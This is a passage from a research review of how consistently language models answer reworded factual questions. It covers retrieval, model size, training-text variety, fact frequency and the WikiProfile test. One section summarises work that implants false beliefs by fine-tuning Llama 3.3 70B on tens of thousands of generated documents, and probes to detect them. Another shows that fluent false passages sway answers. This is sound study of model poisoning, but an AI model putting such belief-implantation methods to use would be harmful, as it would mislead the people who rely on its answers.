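The average ranged from 27% to 52%. Atlas's shared half would be about a third on this stricter measure. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge question set, another model rated the answers 77.8% consistent when documents were retrieved separately for each wording and 88.5% consistent when all wordings used the same documents. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, the figures were 48.2% and 69.7%. Across the six sets, using the same documents raised consistency by 9 to 22 points, but the answers were still 12 to 32 points short of full consistency.

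Developers can train either the retriever or the answering model to be more consistent across wordings. Campese, Moschitti and Lauriola (2025), in *Improving Document Retrieval Coherence for Semantically Equivalent Queries*, penalised a retriever for ranking different documents highest when questions differed only in wording. The retriever became less sensitive to wording and more accurate. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* trained the answering model instead, rewarding each answer for resembling the answers to other wordings of the same question. For questions with short answers, it added a reward for correctness, which guards against the failure that Elazar and colleagues saw when they trained BERT for consistency alone. The answers became more consistent with no loss of accuracy.

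Retrieved documents cannot help if the model ignores them. Fouilhé and colleagues found that when a prompt contradicted a memorised fact, larger models were more likely to answer from memory, with a correlation of 0.53 across 31 models. This was partly because small models had memorised fewer of the facts. The GPT-2 models could not name the author of any book in the test, so they had no memorised answer to give. When Fouilhé and colleagues expanded the false statement into a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models followed the prompt more often. A well-written document may therefore influence a model's answer more than a bare statement does, whether or not the document is true.

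### Awkward sentences and other artefacts

Some of the inconsistency in ParaRel* comes from the awkward sentences and overlapping answer options that Hagström and colleagues labelled. A sentence can be awkward because of its template, as in "Claude Arrieu is native to Paris", or because of the answer inserted into it, as in "Solar Mass is named after Sun".

A different flaw, subjects that contain the answer, makes models look better than they are. In "Nokia N9 is produced by Nokia", a model can copy "Nokia" from the subject under any wording, even if it has not learned who makes the phone. The table gives pairwise consistency with and without each of these features.

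| Facts or pairs of wordings compared | Atlas-base | LLaMA-65B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither template awkward | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| One template awkward | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Both templates awkward | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Answer reads naturally | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Answer reads awkwardly | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| No overlapping answer options | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Overlapping answer options | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
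| Answer not in the subject's name | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Answer in the subject's name | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

For LLaMA-65B, one awkward template lowered consistency by 15 points, nearly four times the gain from using LLaMA-65B instead of LLaMA-7B, a model about one-ninth its size. Answers to two awkward templates agreed even less often than answers to an awkward one and a natural one, so awkward sentences don't simply push a model towards one particular wrong answer. These figures come from only six relations, and awkward templates tend to use rarer words, such as "succumbed", which may contribute to the drop.

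The comparison for overlapping options is weaker because it sets 12 relations against 18 different ones. Most of the 12 concern places, such as where someone was born or died, and these relations may be harder for other reasons.

Easy facts also make the benefit of size look smaller, because in these relations the larger model improved only on facts it could not copy from the question. When the subject contained the answer, LLaMA-7B scored 0.87 and LLaMA-65B scored 0.86. When it didn't, they scored 0.72 and 0.76.

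Awkward English does not fully explain the inconsistency, since LLaMA-65B still gave different answers in 23% of pairs with no awkward template. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a system that writes paraphrases intended to expose unstable answers. The paraphrases that did so for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, were about as long and as grammatically complex as those that did not. The comparison did not cover how natural they sounded.

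### Size in newer models

Later studies mostly find that larger models are more consistent, though the trend is uneven. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) scored how often a model's answers to reworded questions were paraphrases of each other. Llama 2 scored 36.8 with 7 billion parameters, 32.1 with 13 billion and 47.7 with 70 billion. A prompting method raised the smallest model's score to 56.4, higher than the largest model scored without it. *RoParQ* also found that consistency generally rose with size, but that a model fine-tuned on paraphrases could match much larger ones.

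Larger models can also be more sensitive to rewording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that use images and text to score how well a robot carried out an instruction. It counted how often rewording the instruction moved a score across the line between failure and success. Within each model family, this tended to happen more often in the larger models.

#### Small models that never change their answer

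Small models can be consistent without being accurate. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models six multiple-choice tests, with five paraphrases of each question. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, so the less accurate ones tended to change their answers less.

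The accuracy scores suggest why. Six of the small models, from five different developers, had scores almost identical to one another on all six tests, such as 0.22 on one and 0.27 on another. With four options per question, guessing would produce about these scores, but independent guessing would not give different models the same ones. The most likely explanation is that each of the six nearly always chose the same option number, whatever the question. Including such models makes small models as a group look steadier than they are.

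Declining to answer can also lower a model's mismatch rate. Faghih and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the lowest mismatch rate of its family on SimpleQA, at 9.1%, compared with 15.0% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The smallest model declined to answer 90% of the questions and answered none correctly.

#### Comparing models of equal accuracy

Larger models are usually more accurate, which by itself makes them more consistent. Comparing models of different sizes that are about equally accurate helps show whether size has any further effect on consistency.

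Faghih and colleagues provide suitable data. They tested six sizes of Qwen3 with and without thinking, the text a model generates to work on a question before it answers. Thinking makes small models more accurate, so it brings them level with larger ones. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the results fall into three groups:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, original wording | Consistent accuracy |
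|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking | 0.6 billion | 84.0% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 83.1% | 47.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 8 billion | 84.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 1.7 billion | 90.5% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 90.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 91.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 4 billion | 95.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 14 billion | 95.5% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 32 billion | 95.4% | 71.1% |

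Consistent accuracy depends mostly on accuracy. It rises by about 20 to 28 points from the first group to the last. Within the second and third groups, it differs by at most three points and doesn't rise steadily with size. With fewer than 1,000 problems, gaps that small could be due to chance. LLaMA-3.1 clearly leads the first group, but it comes from another family, so its lead may have causes other than size.

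The top group may also be close to the limit of what this test can measure. Each GSM8K problem has about eight paraphrases, and human annotators agreed with the automatic check on 92.4% of the pairs they examined. If the disagreements were spread evenly and independently, about half the problems would include at least one disputed paraphrase (1 − 0.924⁸ ≈ 0.47). A model could fail on some of these because the paraphrase changed the question, which would hide differences between the best models.

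Results on factual questions are less clear. In *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, Campese and Lauriola tested 11 models with 3.8 to 235 billion parameters in English, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese. For each question, they converted the answers to several rewordings into embeddings and averaged the similarity of every pair. This score, semantic coherence, correlated with model size at 0.42 and with accuracy at 0.39. Size and accuracy also correlated with each other at about 0.8, so 11 models are too few to separate their effects.

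Coherence rose with model size in one family and fell in another. GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, was about equally accurate with 20 and 120 billion parameters (29.2% and 29.9%), but its coherence rose from 41.3 to 49.9, which looks like a benefit of size alone. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy rose from 35.1% to 41.3% between the 80- and 235-billion-parameter models, while coherence fell from 49.1 to 46.1. The larger Qwen3 model was also less coherent when Campese and Lauriola used nine rewordings per language instead of three.

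Neither result directly shows whether a model gives the same answer twice. Embeddings reflect phrasing as well as meaning, so the same correct answer worded two ways scores below a perfect match, while two different dates may score as fairly similar. Campese and Lauriola suggest that the largest Qwen3 model simply varied its phrasing more. Because these models got most of the questions wrong, their coherence scores depend largely on how similar their wrong answers were. The gain for GPT-OSS may therefore mean that the larger model repeated the same mistakes more consistently.

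## Invented biographies and the value of varied training text

When a model correctly says where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may have learned this from a biography or from seeing the same question and answer in its training text. Removing that question from the training text wouldn't rule out the second possibility, because rewordings and translations would remain. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem in *Physics of Language Models* by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people.

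In experiments with invented biographies, a model could memorise a biography almost perfectly and still fail to answer simple questions about the person. Its accuracy depended largely on whether the training text included several versions of each person's biography.

### The experiment

Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, main subject of study, employer and the employer's city. Each employer had a fixed city, but a computer chose everything else at random, so a model could not guess an attribute from the name. Each biography had six sentences, one per attribute, each written from one of about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then mentions her childhood in Princeton.

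Allen-Zhu and Li first pretrained the model on the biographies of all 100,000 people. They then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, using questions and answers about half of these people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Finally, they tested it with the same kinds of question about the other half. Its training had included no questions about this second group, so it could not have memorised the answers from earlier questions. Fine-tuning had also covered the question format, so unfamiliarity with the format could not explain a failure.

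The main model used the GPT-2 design and had 124 million parameters. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the right one, averaged over the six attributes.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about people in the other half |
|---|---|
| One wording, with the sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One wording, in one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
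| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, in random orders | 96.6% |

The model in the top row had memorised its text. When it read a biography, it predicted the attributes with over 99% accuracy. More than half of its 9.7% came from birth dates, which it got right 33% of the time. In the standard order, the birth date came straight after the name. A model with over five times as many parameters and more than twice as much training also failed.

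Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording. The model did badly in the top row even though its training text included all of the roughly 50 templates for each attribute, because the templates were spread across different people and each person was described in only one way.

Including the questions in pretraining also worked. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one biography of each person with questions about half the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. It first learned the answers to the training questions and only later connected them with the biographies. However, questions made up 80% of this training text, far more than in ordinary pretraining.

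These scores measure accuracy on one wording of each question, not consistency across paraphrases. But they show an extreme case of brittleness, in which a model can complete a sentence it has read but cannot give the same fact when asked for it.

### What the name alone brings back

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activations. They fed biographies to the pretrained models and tested whether a probe could identify each attribute before that attribute appeared in the text.

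For the model trained on one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer nearly 100% of the time at the word just before the employer's name, but only about 2% of the time at earlier words. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date, university and subject of study. A question about the employer gives only the person's name, so most of the text the model relied on is missing.

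For the model trained on five shuffled rewordings, the probe identified all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them had appeared. When the order changes, the birth date no longer reliably comes before the employer, but the name still comes before both. This makes the name the most dependable clue, and it is also the clue a question supplies.

In another test, the probe received only the name. The probe's accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions across the different kinds of training text. This supports the explanation, although Allen-Zhu and Li did not alter the stored links directly to see whether the answers changed.

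Even with varied biographies, a masked model like BERT did poorly on most attributes, though it did well on birth dates and subjects of study. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a masked model fills in a city from the state named beside it, and so never links the city to the person. Elazar and colleagues would have missed most of this weakness in the ParaRel study, because they kept only facts whose object was a single token.

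### How well-documented people help the rest

Most people do not have five biographies, so Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the pretraining text, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies. The original 100,000 people still had one shuffled biography each. The researchers fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities.

Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probes showed that the model now linked these people's attributes more directly to their names. From training on several versions of some people's biographies, the model had apparently learned a way of storing facts that it applied to everyone.

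The extra text had to resemble the biographies. When Wikipedia articles and books replaced the celebrity biographies, the model's English improved, but it still answered the questions poorly. The celebrity biographies also helped less when their sentences were shuffled and the other people's biographies had a fixed sentence order. The models in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* benefited in a similar way from earlier training on other facts.

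In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) challenge the view that rote learning prevents flexible use. They had eight language models memorise subject-object pairs joined by a meaningless token, then fine-tuned the models on a small set of meaningful prompts. The models learned to use the memorised pairs with those prompts. This is compatible with the biography results if the surrounding text causes the trouble there, because in a bare pair the model can link the object only to the subject.

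### Repetition and variety

In ordinary text, facts that appear often usually appear in many forms, so a model's success with well-known facts could come from either repetition or variety. The biography experiment changed only variety. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so each person's biography appeared about 540 times, either in one version or in five versions that appeared about 108 times each.

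Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, separated the two in a much simpler setting. They trained tiny models on 100 "facts", each a pair of arbitrary tokens, placed in ten templates of filler tokens. During training, each fact appeared in one to nine of the templates, but all facts appeared about equally often overall. They then tested each fact in templates where the model had not seen it.

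The effect of variety depended on whether the fact's position changed between templates. When it did, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates recalled it almost perfectly in those templates but often failed in new ones, and more training didn't help. When the position stayed the same, low variety only slightly delayed learning.

High variety was also a disadvantage early in training. After about 3,000 steps, models trained on text with intermediate variety recalled the most facts in new templates. By 16,000 steps, models trained with high variety had overtaken those trained with very low variety in the settings where low variety caused failures.

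Behnia and colleagues also moved parts of a model trained with high variety into one trained with low variety. Recall in new templates improved only when they replaced both the layer that turns tokens into numbers and the layer that turns numbers back into token probabilities. Models of this size could therefore store the facts in a general form, but training with low variety didn't lead them to do so.

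#### When paraphrases add little

Evidence from larger models is less favourable to simple paraphrasing. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented subjects ten times, 100 steps apart, either repeated word for word or paraphrased. Identical passages raised the probability of the right words more, but the model also forgot them faster, and by the end the gains were similar.

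Training on paraphrased passages made the model less dependent on the original wording. It raised the probability of a reworded sentence almost as much as that of the original. For robustness, this similarity matters more than the size of the overall increase. However, Chang and colleagues measured probabilities, not whether the model's answers were right.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, offer an explanation for the different results. They added 36 recent documents to the training of OLMo-2 models and varied the batch size, which is the number of text sequences a model processes before each update. With small batches, repeating the same document helped for about 20 exposures, after which performance fell sharply. Using the original and nine paraphrases prevented this fall, and performance kept improving until about 40 exposures. With larger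 batches, paraphrases lost most of this advantage, probably because each batch contained more unrelated text, which also limits overfitting to the repeated document.

Allen-Zhu and Li used a batch size of 96, while Chang and colleagues used 2,048 in the runs that Lee and colleagues compare. The number of exposures may matter too, since ten is below the point where repetition began to do harm and 540 is far above it.

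Lee and colleagues found a larger benefit from explaining the same content in different ways. They had a language model turn each document into a textbook chapter, a blog post, and questions and answers, and kept the total amount of relevant text the same. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 under conditions close to its original pretraining. Factual questions asked for something stated in the document, while inference questions required combining statements.

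| Added training text | Factual questions | Inference questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| The original document, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| The original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Only the new explanations | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model trained on the new explanations answered questions better than the one trained on repeated originals, though it was worse at predicting the documents' own phrases. Repeated exposure to the exact answer phrases cannot explain the gain, because the new explanations contained them less often than the originals did. This run lasted only 100 training steps, and in the main experiments a smaller model with 1 billion parameters gained little from such explanations.

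### Adding facts to an existing model

Developers also add facts to models after pretraining, usually by fine-tuning. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Paraphrasing*, found that models answered questions about a document better after fine-tuning on paraphrases of it than on one version. They also trained small networks to reproduce the effect of paraphrasing by disturbing a model's early layers. This method worked better than paraphrases, and combining the two worked better still.

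In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) directly compared repetition with variety. They taught Qwen3 models invented facts, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One method repeated the same statement in two formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

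They then asked new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, the model had to conclude that it would melt. Lenient grading also accepted a reply that stated the relevant fact without answering the question. The difference shows how often a model could state a fact but not use it:

accuracy gap = lenient accuracy − strict accuracy

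The gap was 26–28 percentage points after training on repeated statements and 3–4 points after training on varied examples. Repeating the statements for 192 training steps instead of 24 did not consistently improve answers to questions that required using the fact.

Some of the varied examples involved consequences of the fact, which might have given the model practice at the test questions. So O'Neill and colleagues ran a version whose 24 examples only asked for the fact or restated it. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so most of the benefit did not depend on practice at applying the fact.

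#### Teaching one fact after another

Repetition also damaged the model's recall of facts it had learned earlier. O'Neill and colleagues taught the model 20 facts in sequence, then tested it on the first 19. Strict accuracy was 1% when they had taught every fact by repetition and 46% when they had used varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

In a separate test, the model was taught one fact and then ten more. It answered 8–9% of questions about the first fact correctly if the later ten came as repeated statements, and 44–48% if they came as varied examples. How the first fact was taught made no clear difference.

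Variety may not be the whole explanation, because repeating one sentence also changed the model's parameters more than the same number of steps on varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. Even with varied examples, the model's average score on a set of unrelated tasks fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after training on 20 facts.

The model could fail to answer questions about a fact and still retain traces of it. For facts taught by repetition that the model could no longer use in any answer, the log probability of the original statement typically kept 69% of its increase from training. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later.

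#### How far implanted facts hold

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would stick to an implanted falsehood in different situations. For each of 24 false claims, they separately fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. One claim was that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F.

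The tests went beyond paraphrasing. For the baking claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In other tests, it had to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, or defend its answer against another model over four turns. Most of the implanted claims survived all of these tests, but those that conflicted with basic knowledge did not. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model can therefore use an implanted claim consistently in one kind of task and reject it in another.

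Stating the claim in the prompt instead of training on it also influenced related tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents that each came with a list of the facts they assumed, to make it more likely to accept facts listed in a later prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still abandoned claims more easily when challenged than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim did.

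Slocum and colleagues also varied how diverse the documents were while keeping their number at 40,000. At one extreme, all the documents paraphrased a single description. More variety made little difference to how well the model answered direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved how well the model used the claim in related tasks. In the biography experiment, by contrast, the model needed variety to answer direct questions too. The difference may be because Llama had already been trained on text about many subjects, written in many ways, like the model trained on text about celebrities.

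The number of distinct documents mattered less for plausible claims. With the same amount of training, a small set of documents repeated many times worked about as well as a large set seen once. But for one highly implausible claim, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced the share of answers that agreed with the claim from 80% to 50%.

Slocum and colleagues used probes to compare implanted claims with facts the model had learned normally. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted claims as true. They then trained a stricter probe on a smaller Llama model to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events. The stricter probe may have picked up on quirks of the generated documents, which used more words expressing surprise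 than ordinary web text, so detecting a claim does not necessarily mean that the model treats it as false.

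## Popular and rare facts in frontier models

In the biography experiments, researchers varied how a fact was written while keeping the number of exposures fixed. In ordinary training text, that number varies from fact to fact. For example, far more documents name the capital of France than the bassist of a Scottish band from the 1980s. Models answer questions about frequent facts more accurately, and the few studies that test rewording suggest that those answers also survive it more often.

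However, a model may know a rare fact even when it fails to answer a question about it. In a 2026 test, Gemini-3-Pro could supply 94.5% of rare facts when it saw the text that led up to them, but it often failed when asked for the same facts in a plain question.

### Frequency and accuracy

Researchers can count how often a fact appears in a model's training text only if the developer publishes that text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They defined a fact's frequency as the number of training documents that contain both its subject and its object, such as "France" and "Paris". The probability of a correct answer rose almost linearly with the logarithm of frequency (correlation 0.93). On that scale, going from 10 documents to 100 is the same size step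 as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

Frequency less reliably predicts whether a model will recall a particular fact. For each language, Liu, Wang and colleagues found the frequency threshold that best separated the facts OLMo recalled from those it didn't. In English, a threshold of 108 documents classified 82% of facts correctly. Predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate, because the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly. In Catalan, the model recalled 384 facts that fell below the threshold. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, which seemed to help languages that share its alphabet.

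Many studies estimate frequency from views of the subject's Wikipedia page. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) checked this shortcut by training small models on English Wikipedia. They first labelled the people, places and things that each passage mentions, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. The number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy more closely than page views or counts of either one alone.

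The likely reason is that a famous subject can have obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that models were much better at naming prominent institutions and places than obscure ones, but only slightly better at giving founding dates for the prominent ones.

Accuracy also depends on the name a question uses for its subject. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) asked about the same subjects under their standard names and under alternative names. The accuracy of Pythia-12B, an open model, rose with the frequency of both the subject and the particular name. Replacing a common name with a rare one could therefore make a model answer incorrectly, even though the question means the same thing.

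Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that frequency also affects how a model represents a relation. For some relations, a single linear formula turns the model's activations for almost any subject into those for the matching object. Such formulas worked reliably once subjects and objects appeared together in the training text an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo 1B. A model that uses one formula for a whole relation may depend less on particular wordings, but Merullo and colleagues did not test paraphrases.

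#### Frequency and model size together

In the LMEnt experiments, increasing model size improved accuracy mainly on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, and made little difference to rarer ones. The largest model tested had only 1 billion parameters.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, studied much larger models. They asked 38 of them for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service, which one of the researchers had co-founded, checked whether each reference existed and whether its details were right. Another model judged whether it was relevant. Multiplying the two scores gave a quality between 0 and 1. For 16 models of known size, Smith and colleagues fitted this curve:

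quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 × log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

*P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of published works on the topic. The sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the curve gives a quality of 0.25 on a topic with 1,000 works and 0.57 on a topic with a million. Making the model ten times larger has the same effect as choosing a topic with about 1,600 times as many works.

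The curve accounts for 60% of the variation in quality. Size alone accounts for 42%, and the topic adds 18%. The number of works is an imperfect stand-in for frequency, because a topic with a million papers also gives a model far more real papers to name.

The 38 models included some from 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best average, 0.847. It scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. But across all 24 topics, its scores barely correlated with the number of works (0.02). Smith and colleagues attribute this to most of its scores being close to the maximum. The effect of popularity also depends on the model. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), Llama 4 Scout produced less than 10% of the expected facts for both popular and obscure subjects.

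### Frequency and stability

All of these studies measured accuracy, and an accurate model can still change its answers. Three experiments come closer to measuring stability.

Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, had GPT-4.1-mini generate facts about ancient Babylon. In each run, the model listed facts about King Hammurabi, then about every new name in that list, and so on until no new names came up. Across ten runs at temperature 0, the similarity of the names, counting only exact matches, was 0.51 for the most popular quarter and 0.22 for names missing from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each run's later questions depended on its earlier answers, so one small early difference could lead to many others. The model may also have invented some of the names missing from Wikidata.

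Frequent facts also seem more likely to survive damage to the model. When Liu and colleagues switched off the neurons linked to a relation in Llama 2, some answers stayed correct. For most of the 12 relations, the facts behind those answers appeared more often than the lost ones in Dolma, an open text collection used in place of Llama's unpublished training data. The difference was statistically significant in the 13-billion-parameter model (p = 0.03) but not in the 7-billion-parameter one (p = 0.11).

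Gottesman and colleagues tested whether a model's answers survive contradiction by putting a false statement such as "The capital of France is Rome" in the prompt and then asking the model to complete the same sentence. The model was most likely to give the false answer when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. Facts were also easier to override if the model had switched more often between getting them right and wrong during training.

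All three results favour frequent facts, but none of the experiments reworded a question.

### The WikiProfile test

A model may give a wrong answer because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but failed to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a test to distinguish these two cases. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Gemini-2.5-Pro selected the facts and wrote the questions, and a check using Google Search removed questions with more than one possible answer.

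One of the facts is that bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. The ten questions about each fact fall into three groups:

- Two encoding questions supply the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. In one, the model continues the sentence. In the other, a question replaces the unfinished sentence.
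- Four recall questions supply no Wikipedia text. Two are direct, which means they ask for whatever comes later in the source text (here, Paterson). Two are reverse and ask for what comes first (the band). Each direction has one wording close to Wikipedia's and one that is more conversational.
- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the recall questions with four options each.

Each model answered every question eight times at temperature 1. Another model graded the replies, and the grade for a question left out replies that were only partly right or gave no answer:

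grade = correct replies ÷ (correct replies + incorrect replies)

A fact counts as encoded if, with thinking turned off, the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions. It counts as known only if the grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues ran the recall questions both with and without thinking.

The study tested 13 models. The newest were GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 models, which are no longer the leading systems. The table shows results for eight of them. Its figures are percentages of all facts, except in the last column.

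| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known | Share of encoded facts known without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 69 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47 |
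| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6 |

The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall a quarter to a third of those they had encoded. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.2 encoded fewer facts than GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 recalled more facts than GPT-5 when neither used thinking.

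The encoding questions seem to miss very little, since fewer than 0.5% of facts were known without thinking but not encoded. Developers are especially likely to train on Wikipedia, so the high encoding rates may not hold for facts from other sources.

#### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21.3 points.

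Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all facts that the model both encoded and recalled:

popular facts: 0.995 × 0.846 = 84.2%

rare facts: 0.945 × 0.633 = 59.8%

If the model had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, and its recall rate for encoded rare facts had stayed the same, the figure for rare facts would be 63.0%. Encoding therefore accounts for only about 3 points of the 24-point gap between popular and rare facts.

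Older studies usually attributed poor performance on rare facts to models not having stored them, and that is still largely true of small models. Calderon and colleagues argue that the main problem for the strongest models is now recall.

The definitions exaggerate this contrast. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in at least one out of two attempts, but as known only if it succeeds in four out of four. If results on different questions about the same fact were independent, Gemini-3-Pro's recall rates would correspond to success on 96% of individual recall questions for popular facts and 89% for rare ones, because 0.96⁴ is about 0.85 and 0.89⁴ is about 0.63. Its encoding rates would correspond to success on 93% and 77% of individual encoding questions. Popularity would then matter more for encoding than for recall.

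Real results for different questions about the same fact aren't independent, since a model that passes one will probably pass the others. If a model always passed or failed all of them together, the published gaps of 5 and 21.3 points would also apply to individual questions. Real results fall between independence and this case, so the size of the difference between encoding and recall is uncertain. The result does establish that Gemini-3-Pro can produce most rare facts in some context but fails to produce many of them in others.

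#### Reverse questions

A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" may fail to produce A when prompted with B. Researchers call this the reversal curse. One explanation is that the model learns the link in only one direction.

In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. But in multiple-choice form, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models encode the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer to the reverse question.

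Multiple choice can make a question easier for reasons unrelated to the link between the two names. A model can rule out wrong options or choose the one it associates most strongly with the topic. The answer to a reverse question is often the title of the Wikipedia page, which may make it easier to pick out. The result shows some association between the two names, but that link could be much weaker than a model would need to produce the name unaided.

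#### Larger models of one family

Gemma 3 comes in four sizes, which allows a comparison of models with similar training. From the 1-billion-parameter model to the 27-billion-parameter model, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% to 23%, while the share encoded but not known rose from 13.0% to 31.6%. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that scaling increases what a model stores without necessarily improving its access to it.

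The last column of the table supports the view that recall improves greatly with size. The smallest Gemma model recalled 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the largest recalled 47%. The number of encoded facts the model couldn't recall still went up, because the largest model had encoded so many more. A developer who looked only at that number would wrongly conclude that the larger model was worse at recall.

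Even so, the largest Gemma model recalled fewer than half of the facts it had encoded. It also probably has far fewer parameters (27 billion) than the leading models, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

#### Rewording

WikiProfile also tests rewording directly, with a formal and a conversational version of each recall question. One conversational version is "Which band was formed by Bobby Paterson with three guys from Friends Again?" The formal version begins "What is the name of the band" and has "three former members" instead of "three guys".

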